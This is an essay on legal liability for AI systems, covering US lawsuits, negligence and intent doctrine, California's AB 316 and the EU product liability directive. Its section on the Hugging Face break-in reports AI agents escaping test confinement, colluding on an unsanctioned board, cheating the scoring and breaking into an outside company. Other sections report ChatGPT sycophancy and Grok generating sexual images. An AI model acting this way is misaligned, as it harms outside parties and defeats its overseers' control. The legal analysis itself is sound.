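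Tesla's appeal was still pending in July 2026. That month the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news report *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (ifeng, 2026). They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million, but the finding that Tesla was partly responsible would stand.

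### St. Clair v. xAI

In January 2026 Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued Musk's AI company, xAI. She alleges that its chatbot, Grok, altered photographs at users' request to show her naked or in sexual poses, and that some of the originals were from her childhood. Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) notes that she did not sue the people who wrote the prompts. Victims of fake sexual images have usually sued the people who made them, but those people may be anonymous or have no money.

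St. Clair's claims include defects in design, manufacturing and warnings. The design claim is the most natural, since xAI could have trained Grok to refuse requests for such images or added a filter. For the manufacturing claim, she would need to show that Grok departed from what xAI intended, which might be difficult if it responded to many users in the same way. xAI could argue that users misused Grok, but that argument is weak if the company knew what people were asking for. St. Clair alleges that xAI produced many more such images after she complained.

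No court has ruled on whether Grok was defective. The judge in New York refused the plaintiff's early requests for a restraining order and an injunction, Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026) reported. The parties have since fought mainly over where to hold the case. The terms of service of X, Musk's social network, require users to bring federal lawsuits in the Northern District of Texas, and xAI countersued over the matter. In July, Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) reported that the judge would not pause the transfer to Texas.

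### The ChatGPT cases

In February 2026 a California court brought together 12 lawsuits against OpenAI as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed thoughts of suicide and gave people information about how to harm themselves. They blame a sycophantic design, inadequate safety testing and a rushed launch. The allegations are unproven, and the title of the proceedings does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product.

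In one of the best-known complaints, the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, say that ChatGPT fostered an emotional dependence in their son and should have responded differently to signs that he was in danger. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) observes that plaintiffs in such cases target guardrails, default settings and marketing rather than individual answers. They do so partly to avoid an argument about protected speech. OpenAI has responded that Raine misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms. A court would have to consider whether the company should have expected a distressed teenager to do that.

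The failed GPT-4o update of April 2025 could give these plaintiffs only limited help. It was in use for only a few days, and many of the complaints describe conversations over several months, so the plaintiffs need to identify a fault in the versions that they or their relatives used.

More cases are likely. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law, an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three further suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. That allegation will be a hard test of the distinction between design and content, because writers have long made the same claim about life in books. The plaintiffs have a stronger case when they argue that the system kept a child talking for months without detecting what was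 happening.

### Lawsuits by states

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that has contributed to mass shootings and suicides, and seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Stan reports that the penalties could run into billions of dollars. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) suggests that, whether or not Florida wins, the lawsuit gives other plaintiffs a model to follow and shows legislators which problems they might address.

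Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". Because these claims concern what a company told the public, a state may be able to win without proposing a better model or settling whether ChatGPT is a product. One such suit succeeded at trial in the same week as the K.G.M. verdict, when a New Mexico jury found that Meta had harmed children's mental health in violation of state law.

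California's lawsuit of 16 November against OpenAI is about the break-in at Hugging Face. The state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). No court has yet ruled on that allegation. OpenAI had not released the agents to consumers, so the usual question of whether a product was defective when the maker sold it hardly applies.

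## Can a developer be at fault for conduct it did not intend?

Hugging Face was the victim of OpenAI's test, not a customer complaining about a product. Product defect law is of little use to a victim in that position, who has to show that the developer behaved wrongly. The usual claim is negligence, which does not require the developer to have intended the harm.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

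Negligence has four elements:

1. Duty: the developer owed the plaintiff reasonable care. American courts usually accept this if the developer's conduct created a risk of physical injury, and are more reluctant if the only loss is money.
2. Breach: the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have taken in its position.
3. Causation: the carelessness led to the harm, and the harm was of a kind that the missing care should have guarded against.
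4. Damage: the plaintiff suffered a loss that the law recognises.

To decide whether a defendant breached a duty of care, many American courts weigh the cost of a precaution against its benefit. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board. Omitting a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the loss and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, P is the reduction in probability.

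Suppose that a properly isolated test environment costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $50 million loss by 10 percentage points. Its expected benefit is 0.10 × $50 million, or $5 million, so a developer that goes without it has probably breached its duty. The benefit would equal the cost at a reduction of 4 points. If good monitoring had already removed most of the risk, and isolation would cut it by only another 3 points, the benefit would be $1.5 million and the developer could reasonably do without it.

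A careless developer can still avoid liability if the claimant cannot prove that the carelessness caused the harm. In both rows below, the precaution cuts the risk by 10 percentage points, so leaving it out is equally careless.

| Chance of loss without the precaution | Chance with it | Share of losses it would have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2% | 10/12, or 83% |
| 25% | 15% | 10/25, or 40% |

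The plaintiff must normally show that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented her loss. On these figures alone, she succeeds in the first row and fails in the second. (The shares assume that the precaution never causes new losses, though retraining sometimes does.) Improvements to trained systems often resemble the second row, because more footage or a better objective makes an error rarer without eliminating it. The plaintiff then needs evidence about her own accident as well as the average.

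*Walters v. OpenAI* shows how a claim can fail on breach. ChatGPT told a journalist that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. It had made up the accusation. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, because Walters had not shown that the company failed to do anything a reasonable developer would have done. The judge refused to hold that releasing a model known to make mistakes is careless in itself, since that would amount to strict liability. Walters had also suffered no damage, because the journalist had not believed the story.

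### The exact act or the kind of harm?

A developer's most natural defence is that nobody could have predicted what the model did. Courts generally require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not how it came about or how bad it was. The court must then decide what counts as a kind of harm, and two British cases about burns show that the outcome can depend heavily on that decision.

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps around an open manhole in Edinburgh. A boy knocked one into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held that burns from a lamp were foreseeable, so it did not matter that nobody had expected an explosion. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker knocked a cover into a vat of molten liquid. The employer could have foreseen a splash, but a chemical reaction made the liquid erupt and burn a man standing nearby.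 The Court of Appeal rejected the man's claim because it treated an eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash.

For trained systems, it makes sense to describe the harm only as specifically as a developer would need to choose a precaution. A developer that isolates a hacking test from the internet protects every outside company, so it doesn't need to know which one its agents would attack. If the same precaution would have dealt with both the expected accident and the actual one, the developer's failure to foresee the details is a weak excuse.

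A developer that publishes an evaluation showing a failure in its own model can't later say it was unaware of the problem. Its competitors will also find that harder to say, since a reasonable company follows research in its field. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hilbert calculates is 630,000 people if the service has 900 million weekly users. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's illness, but the company can hardly say that it could not have foreseen a conversation with a delusional user.

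A developer is answerable for what reasonable testing would have revealed as well as for what it knew, so ignorance is a poor defence for a company that chose not to test. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), a commentary by the lawyer Lena Kempe, advises companies to record their test results because these records are a crucial defence in a lawsuit. This is good advice for a company that acts on its results, but if a company finds a serious fault and releases the model anyway, the same records are likely to help the plaintiff.

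A developer who foresees a harm is not necessarily careless. Every maker of a pedestrian detector can foresee that it will fail to detect someone. Whether the maker did enough to reduce that risk depends on what precautions were available and what they cost.

### Laws that require intention

Many crimes, and some civil wrongs such as fraud, require the defendant to have intended something or known something. The main US law on computer intrusion, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), shows how badly this fits a trained system. Three of its provisions could apply to a break-in:

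| Conduct | Required state of mind |
|---|---|
| Entering a computer without authorisation and obtaining information | Intentional access |
| Sending code that damages a computer | Knowing transmission and intentional damage |
| Entering a computer without authorisation and damaging it | Intentional access, but only recklessness about the damage |

Nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended to enter Hugging Face's systems. Krook (2026) observes in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that software is not a legal person and, in law, has no mind that could be guilty. So when software carries out an intrusion that would plainly be a crime if an employee did it, there may be nobody who is criminally liable.

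Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's note to clients, see a way around this in the third provision. They argue that a company may be reckless if it switches off safeguards, gives a capable model the task of exploiting software and leaves it a route to the internet. Such a company may well be reckless, but under this provision recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional.

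The two cited precedents both concern unexpected damage after deliberate access, whereas in the Hugging Face case nobody had ordered the access itself. In 1988, Robert Morris released a self-replicating program that he meant to enter other people's computers. It spread much further than he expected, and an appeals court upheld his conviction. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court let a claim proceed over a remote software update that Porsche had deliberately sent to a car and that unintentionally damaged it.

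A prosecutor could also argue wilful blindness, which the US Supreme Court defines as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirming it. This is harder to prove than carelessness. A company that missed alerts because nobody was monitoring them has not deliberately avoided the facts, unless it cut back the monitoring to avoid learning them.

Legislators could remove the requirement of intention, but that requirement protects people who open the wrong file or follow a bad link. A separate offence for developers would be narrower. The law firm Mishcon de Reya asks whether Britain, whose computer misuse law dates from 1990, should make it a crime to release a dangerous system recklessly or negligently. Krook goes further and proposes strict liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risk, along with an offence of knowingly bypassing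 an AI agent's guardrails. A recklessness offence seems easier to defend than a strict liability offence, because a criminal conviction condemns the defendant, and a developer could be strictly liable despite taking every reasonable precaution.

### Risky agents without intentions

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose a more general solution in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024). They note that companies already act through agents, usually employees, and that the law often judges conduct by an objective standard, regardless of anyone's actual state of mind. Because an AI program has no intentions, they would always judge AI by objective standards. Courts could ask whether the people responsible for the program took reasonable care, hold them strictly liable, or presume that they intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of what the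 program did.

The underlying principle is that a company should not be able to lower its duty of care by replacing a human agent with a program. If a bank would be liable for a clerk who deceived a customer, it should also be liable when a chatbot does so, even though the chatbot could not have intended to deceive. Ayres and Balkin place responsibility on the people and companies that design and use the program, because they create the risk. A developer whose model sometimes defames people or copies protected works would have to take reasonable steps to reduce the risk, such as filtering outputs.

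One objection is that some intention requirements exist to protect the defendant's freedom. An American politician who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, because otherwise people would be afraid to criticise politicians. Holding developers to a standard of reasonable care instead would restrict what chatbots can tell people about those in power. Ayres and Balkin can answer that the freedom to invent crimes is not worth protecting, and that a developer can reduce invention without suppressing criticism. How far a developer can do this depends on engineering and changes with each generation of models.

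The presumption of intention treats a company as having meant to do what it should have foreseen. This may be a useful fiction when a court is deciding only who should compensate a victim, but in a criminal trial it would erase the difference between negligence and purpose, which is much of what the trial is meant to establish.

### The "operational agency" proposal

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts look more closely at the AI system itself and treat three of its features as evidence about the people behind it. They agree that AI should not be a legal person, and compare their approach to other legal fictions, such as the Roman rules that made masters liable for business their slaves conducted.

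| Feature of the system | Stands in for | Possible evidence in a hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Intent | How persistently the agents pursued a higher score |
| Predictive processing | Foresight | Whether the agents anticipated the effects of their actions |
| Safety architecture | Standard of care | Filters, isolation and monitoring, and who removed any of them |

A second tool, the operational agency graph, maps how people, companies and AI systems influenced one another, so that a court can divide responsibility among developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users. In Mukherjee and Chang's example, a user asks an AI for a report on market trends, and the AI creates several subordinate agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user's instruction was lawful and general, the developer can say that its product has many legitimate uses, and neither the AI nor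 its agents can be defendants. The graph would show which human choices made the copying likely.

The third feature is the most useful, because people design, pay for and remove safeguards, and their decisions are direct evidence of the care they took. The first two are more doubtful. A model may predict a consequence that no employee thought of, so its prediction is not evidence of what employees foresaw. According to the plaintiff in one lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, some agents wrote that what they were doing was out of scope and unethical. If nobody read those words at the time, they support a claim of negligence, because better monitoring might have stopped the attack, but they don't show that anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing.

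Evidence about the machine's "intent" could also distract a jury from the company's conduct, because a vivid transcript of an agent scheming makes it easy to blame the agent. Mukherjee and Chang want the framework to expose human choices that a system's autonomy hides, and a judge would have to make sure that lawyers used it that way.

### Companies that act through software

In American law, an agent has to be a person, and software is only a tool that a person uses. Agency law, which makes employers answer for their employees' wrongs, therefore does not treat AI systems as agents, though it looks like an ideal model for them. Two well-known cases reach results similar to those of agency law without treating the software as an agent.

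In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

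Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called that "a remarkable submission", and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site more than another. Air Canada gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal decided the case without knowing whether a programmer had written the wrong answer or a model had learned to produce it. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply to most companies that use chatbots to answer customers.

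In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued a supplier of hiring software rather than its customers. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. He alleges that one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that Workday could be the employers' agent under anti-discrimination law if, as Mobley alleged, they had delegated to it the job of rejecting applicants. The agent in this theory is the company, not its software. Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let Mobley pursue one of disparate impact, an existing rule that fits learned behaviour because it covers practices that disadvantage a protected group whatever anyone intended.

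In the 2024 ruling, the court decided only that the claim could proceed, although Hilbert describes Workday as having been held liable. In May 2025 Lin allowed the claim to go forward as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over who had applied since September 2020, and that July she included applicants screened by HiredScore, a company Workday had bought. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in that period. Lin did not decide in either 2025 order whether the software discriminates, which Workday denies.

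Hilbert also notes that the agency approach can make a deployer responsible for an AI system that acts as its agent, but it is unclear how the approach would apply to the developer whose training decisions gave the system its tendencies. If Workday had built its tool on another firm's model, Mobley's theory would cover Workday but not that firm.

### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California has written the result in *Moffatt* into a more general law. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Its central sentence, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, and bars the defence "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm".

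The law therefore applies to the base-model developer, the fine-tuner, the deployer and even an individual user. It creates no new right to sue, and it expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

| A defendant's argument | Under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| The model did it by itself | Barred |
| No reasonable developer could have foreseen harm of this kind | Allowed |
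| The harm would have happened anyway | Allowed |
| The deployer removed our safeguards | Allowed, as evidence of shared fault |
| Nobody here knew, where the claim requires knowledge | Probably allowed |

A competent lawyer can turn the first argument into the second, so AB 316 will rarely decide a case alone. It mainly stops a company from treating the model as an independent wrongdoer whose acts break the chain of causation, as a burglar's might, so the company has to defend its own decisions.

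The last row matters in a lawsuit that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, brought against OpenAI on 29 September 2026. LASST relies on AB 316 and on California's computer crime law, which applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST accuses OpenAI's staff of acting "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST needs that allegation because knowledge is part of the offence, and although AB 316 bars a defence, LASST must still prove its own case.

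AB 316 also may not cover this lawsuit, since it applies to AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The agents broke into Hugging Face, but LASST's own injury is the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the attack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, also reports that OpenAI has called the case completely without merit.

### The Hugging Face break-in

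METR and another research group, Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly confined to its own environment, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had found a way to cheat on the test within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. Hugging Face believed the agents were after the answers, and METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, but on either account they were pursuing a higher score.

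Three investigators spent only six days in total at OpenAI's offices, according to the report's opening, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. That was enough to establish the scale of the attack, but conclusions about motive depend on how well the agents' written reasoning reflects why they acted.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped.

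Some of the evidence for foreseeability was public beforehand. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points to a research paper of 11 May about the same hacking test, ExploitGym, with OpenAI staff among its 16 authors. In that paper's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 targets, but only 120 counted because in the other 90 it had exploited a weakness other than the one assigned. OpenAI could reply that using the wrong weakness inside a test is different from attacking another company. That reply would be stronger if the paper had been OpenAI's only warning. According to LASST's complaint, as Bot Mutiny describes it, the agents had reached the internet by 26 May. OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July and restarted the tests two days later. If those dates are right, OpenAI had a warning about its own agents and test environment, and the main thing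 it still had to predict was who the victim would be.

Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. The company has also said it is isolating its tests better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring.

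The first point is fair as a complaint about enforcement, since Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems, but it is a weak defence to a charge of carelessness. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but Judge Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. OpenAI could also foresee a problem that every laboratory knew about. Courts would normally accept the safeguards the company added later only as evidence of what was feasible.

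California sued for unfair competition (unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices) and public nuisance (interference with rights the public shares), not negligence. Foreseeability still matters to both claims, but the state may have to prove more than that. In a 2017 case about lead paint, a California appeals court required proof that the manufacturers actually knew of the hazard they were creating. If the same rule applies here, the state would have to show that OpenAI knew its tests endangered outsiders, though not that it knew which company its agents would attack. The complaint cites OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered hacking, which would help prove that knowledge.

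Hugging Face would be the obvious plaintiff in a negligence case. It reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and it presumably spent money responding, but much of that loss may be purely financial. LASST's founder said his organisation sued partly because Hugging Face was not doing so.

The state is asking the court to order changes to how OpenAI tests its models and the return of any profits from the alleged violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that it also seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company, for every proven violation of the unfair competition law. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, while publicly disclosing 27 incidents. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties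 would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. They could be far larger if the court instead counted a violation for every customer the company's safety promises misled.

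## How does European law treat products that learn?

California's case against OpenAI may depend on what the company knew. In the European Union, people injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that anyone knew of the danger or was careless. They have had that right since 1985, but lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 law and defines software as a product.

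A directive sets out what member states' own laws must achieve. This one covers products that reach the market, or that a business first uses, after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected the date in May 2026 because the original wording left out products sold on 9 December. The 1985 law still governs older products, so the first rulings under the new directive are probably years away.

### What counts as a product

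Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lists software as a product, alongside electricity and raw materials. Recital 13, which guides courts but does not bind them, counts AI systems as software, whether they run on the customer's device or the company's servers, and treats their providers as manufacturers. OpenAI therefore could not avoid the directive by calling ChatGPT a service.

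Information is not a product, however. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper defective. A chatbot could give the same advice, and no court has yet decided whether its answer would count as information or as the software's behaviour. The second seems more natural, because the recital excludes the content of files such as e-books, whereas a chatbot produces its answer by running.

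The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a product, the manufacturer, not the volunteers who wrote it, is liable for its defects. Software does not qualify for the exemption just because it is free of charge, so a company that gives away a model to attract paying customers may not qualify.

### A monitor that learns to stay silent

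Suppose a woman in Germany with a lung disease buys a bedside monitor in January 2027. A French company makes the monitor, and a small Dutch firm supplies the model inside it. The model gives her breathing a danger score from 0 to 1, and an alarm sounds if the score is above 0.5.

The model keeps learning once the monitor is in her bedroom. When somebody silences an alarm within ten seconds, the software counts it as false and adjusts the model's parameters so that similar breathing scores lower. Over 14 months her husband silences dozens of alarms, nearly all of them false. One night in March 2028 her oxygen falls dangerously. The model as she bought it would have scored her breathing at 0.62, but the adjusted model scores it at 0.41. The monitor stays silent, and she suffers brain damage.

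Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that "a person is entitled to expect". Courts ask what the public at large may expect, and they consider all the circumstances. Several factors on the article's list help the patient:

- the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale
- the needs of the people for whom the maker intended the product
- the failure of a safety product, such as an alarm, to do its job

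Recital 32 adds that a manufacturer "should remain liable" for the harm that results when its design lets a product "develop unexpected behaviour". The EU's legislators thus took the opposite view, at least about compensation, from Matthias, who thought it unjust to hold manufacturers liable for machines that learn in use.

The directive sets no acceptable miss rate, so the French company can argue that every alarm misses some emergencies. It might show that learning cut false alarms by 80% while raising missed emergencies from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, and that people switch off monitors that keep waking them. The court would have to decide whether the public would accept that trade-off. The public probably would not accept it in a device that ill people rely on while asleep. A warning in the manual that the alarm may become less sensitive would not be enough, because under recital 31 information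 cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

Unlike plaintiffs in many American states, the patient does not have to propose a better design. But she cannot win just by pointing to a safer update released in April 2028, because under Article 7(3) a better version does not by itself make the earlier one defective.

### Defects that appear after the sale

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it can still supply updates, directly or through another company. The French company can update the monitor, so it cannot escape liability by showing that the model was safe in January 2027.

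This could tempt a company to give up its ability to send updates. That would not help it much here, because the monitor left the factory with a learning method that treated a silenced alarm as a false one. The patient could argue that this method was the defect and was present from the first day.

The directive makes the manufacturer liable if a missing update leaves the product unsafe, unless the manufacturer provided the update and the owner failed to install it. It does not require anyone to supply updates.

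### Suppliers and people who modify a model

Article 8 makes the French company liable for the whole monitor, including the model. The Dutch firm is also liable if a defect in its model made the monitor defective. If the manufacturer were outside the EU, the patient could also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A company that puts its brand on someone else's product counts as a manufacturer too.

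So does anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Existing safety rules may say which changes are substantial. If they do not, Article 4(18) applies two tests, and a change must meet both:

1. It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
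2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

A home-care company that retrained the monitors on its own patients' data and rented them out could therefore become their manufacturer. It would escape liability if it proved that the defect lay in a part it had not affected. Proving this would be easy if the company had replaced the screen and the battery then caught fire, but much harder after retraining, which can change any of a model's outputs.

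Recital 40 of the new directive says that an AI system's continuous learning can itself be a substantial modification. The law then treats the product as new from the moment of the change, which restarts the ten-year period after which claims normally expire. A device sold in 2025 might also come under the directive if it changed substantially in 2027.

Planned learning is less likely to count as a substantial change. Under the AI Act, changes to a high-risk system are not substantial if the provider planned them and the original assessment covered them. The FDA's change control plans work in a similar way. But a manufacturer that wrote in its risk assessment that alarms might become less sensitive could hardly argue later that nobody could have discovered the problem.

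### What the patient must show

The patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but she does not have the monitor's records. Under Article 9, once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the French company to disclose what it holds. She might ask for the monitor's log, the history of its parameters and the tests of the learning method.

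The order must be necessary and proportionate. A court can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees them, and it can require the company to present technical evidence in an understandable form. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls the disclosure duty a significant change for countries where courts have traditionally ordered little disclosure. Belgium's government has acknowledged that the duty goes beyond its existing law. The French company can also ask for evidence, such as the patient's medical records.

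Article 10 then lets the court presume some of what she would otherwise have to prove.

| If the patient shows that | The court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence when required | A defect |
| The monitor broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury | A defect |
| The monitor was defective, and the injury is typical of such a defect | Causation |
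| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both |

An alarm that stays silent while its owner suffocates looks like an obvious malfunction, but the company may reply that the software worked as designed. The last row matters most for trained systems. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complexity that can make proof excessively difficult. Under the recital, a claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works or why its features make her case hard to prove.

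The directive does not define "likely" as a percentage. Suppose a timely alarm would have prevented the brain damage in 70% of such emergencies. That would not meet the usual standard in German courts, which requires enough certainty to silence reasonable doubt, but it could well be enough for the presumption. She may not need the last row for causation, since brain damage is a typical result of a failed breathing alarm.

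The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that her oxygen level fell so fast that nobody could have helped her in time. If the evidence is inconclusive, the presumption stands and the company loses.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Even if the patient proves everything the claim requires, Article 11(1)(e) gives the company a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. Lawyers call this the development risk defence. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so the company cannot defend itself by saying it had not read the research.

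The company would probably fail here, even if nobody predicted the score of 0.41. Hospitals have long known that people silence alarms out of irritation or exhaustion, and engineers could have tested what the model learned from that.

Emergent misalignment is a better candidate for the defence, since researchers first reported it in 2025. A developer releasing an affected model now could not use the defence, but it is less clear whether the developer of a model that was already on sale could. Article 11 refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or" while the manufacturer controlled it, so a company might argue that the earlier date is enough. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which suggests that a company able to send updates has to keep up with the research.

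Article 18 lets countries depart from this defence. They can keep existing rules that make manufacturers liable for undiscoverable defects if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. New rules are allowed only for specific categories of products, and must serve the public interest and be proportionate. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude the defence, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

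### Who pays for the silent alarm

Suppose the patient's loss is €2 million. The French company and the Dutch firm are jointly and severally liable, so she can collect the whole sum from either. If her health insurer has paid for her treatment, it may be able to take over that part of her claim.

The Dutch firm has a defence if the French company told it to treat silenced alarms as false, because a component maker is not liable for a defect caused by the manufacturer's instructions. The French company would then bear the whole loss. If the Dutch firm chose the method itself, the French company could pay the patient and try to recover money from the Dutch firm. The two companies could have ruled out such a claim by contract if the Dutch firm was small enough. No contract or term of use can limit what either company owes the patient.

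The husband's part in training the model makes little difference, because a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce liability, and silencing an alarm at three in the morning is foreseeable use. A court could reduce the patient's compensation if she had carelessly failed to install a safety update.

### How the AI Act affects a claim

The AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation. It affects their claims mainly through Article 10 of the Product Liability Directive, under which courts presume a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to protect against the kind of harm the claimant suffered.

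Medical devices that contain AI and need an outside body's approval are generally high-risk systems under the Act. Their providers must manage risks, check their training data, keep automatic logs and allow for human oversight. If a system keeps learning, its provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later operation. The provider of a monitor that learned from irritated users might well have broken this last rule. A missing log can also lead to a presumption that the product is defective (recital 46 of the directive).

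Complying with the AI Act gives a company a defence only if compliance itself caused the defect. Complying with a duty to test or keep records would rarely cause one.

The high-risk duties do not help the patient because her monitor went on sale before they applied. They were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the AI omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed a core part of the Act. Parliament and the member states had both entered the negotiations proposing 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. Until the duties apply, a claimant cannot rely on a breach of them and has to use other safety law, which for the monitor includes the EU's existing regulation on medical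 devices.

### Losses outside the directive

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for the kinds of damage listed in Article 6, which now include medically recognised psychological harm and lost data. The directive also drops the €500 that claimants previously had to bear when a product damaged their property (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
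| Depression that a doctor attributes to months of conversation with a defective chatbot | Yes |
| Family photographs that a faulty update erases | Yes, unless the owner can restore them free of charge |
| A laptop for home and work that a defective charger burns | Yes |
| The same laptop, if its owner used it only for work | No |
| A freelancer's client files | No |
| Money that a shopping agent wastes | No |
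| A job lost because screening software discriminates by age | No |

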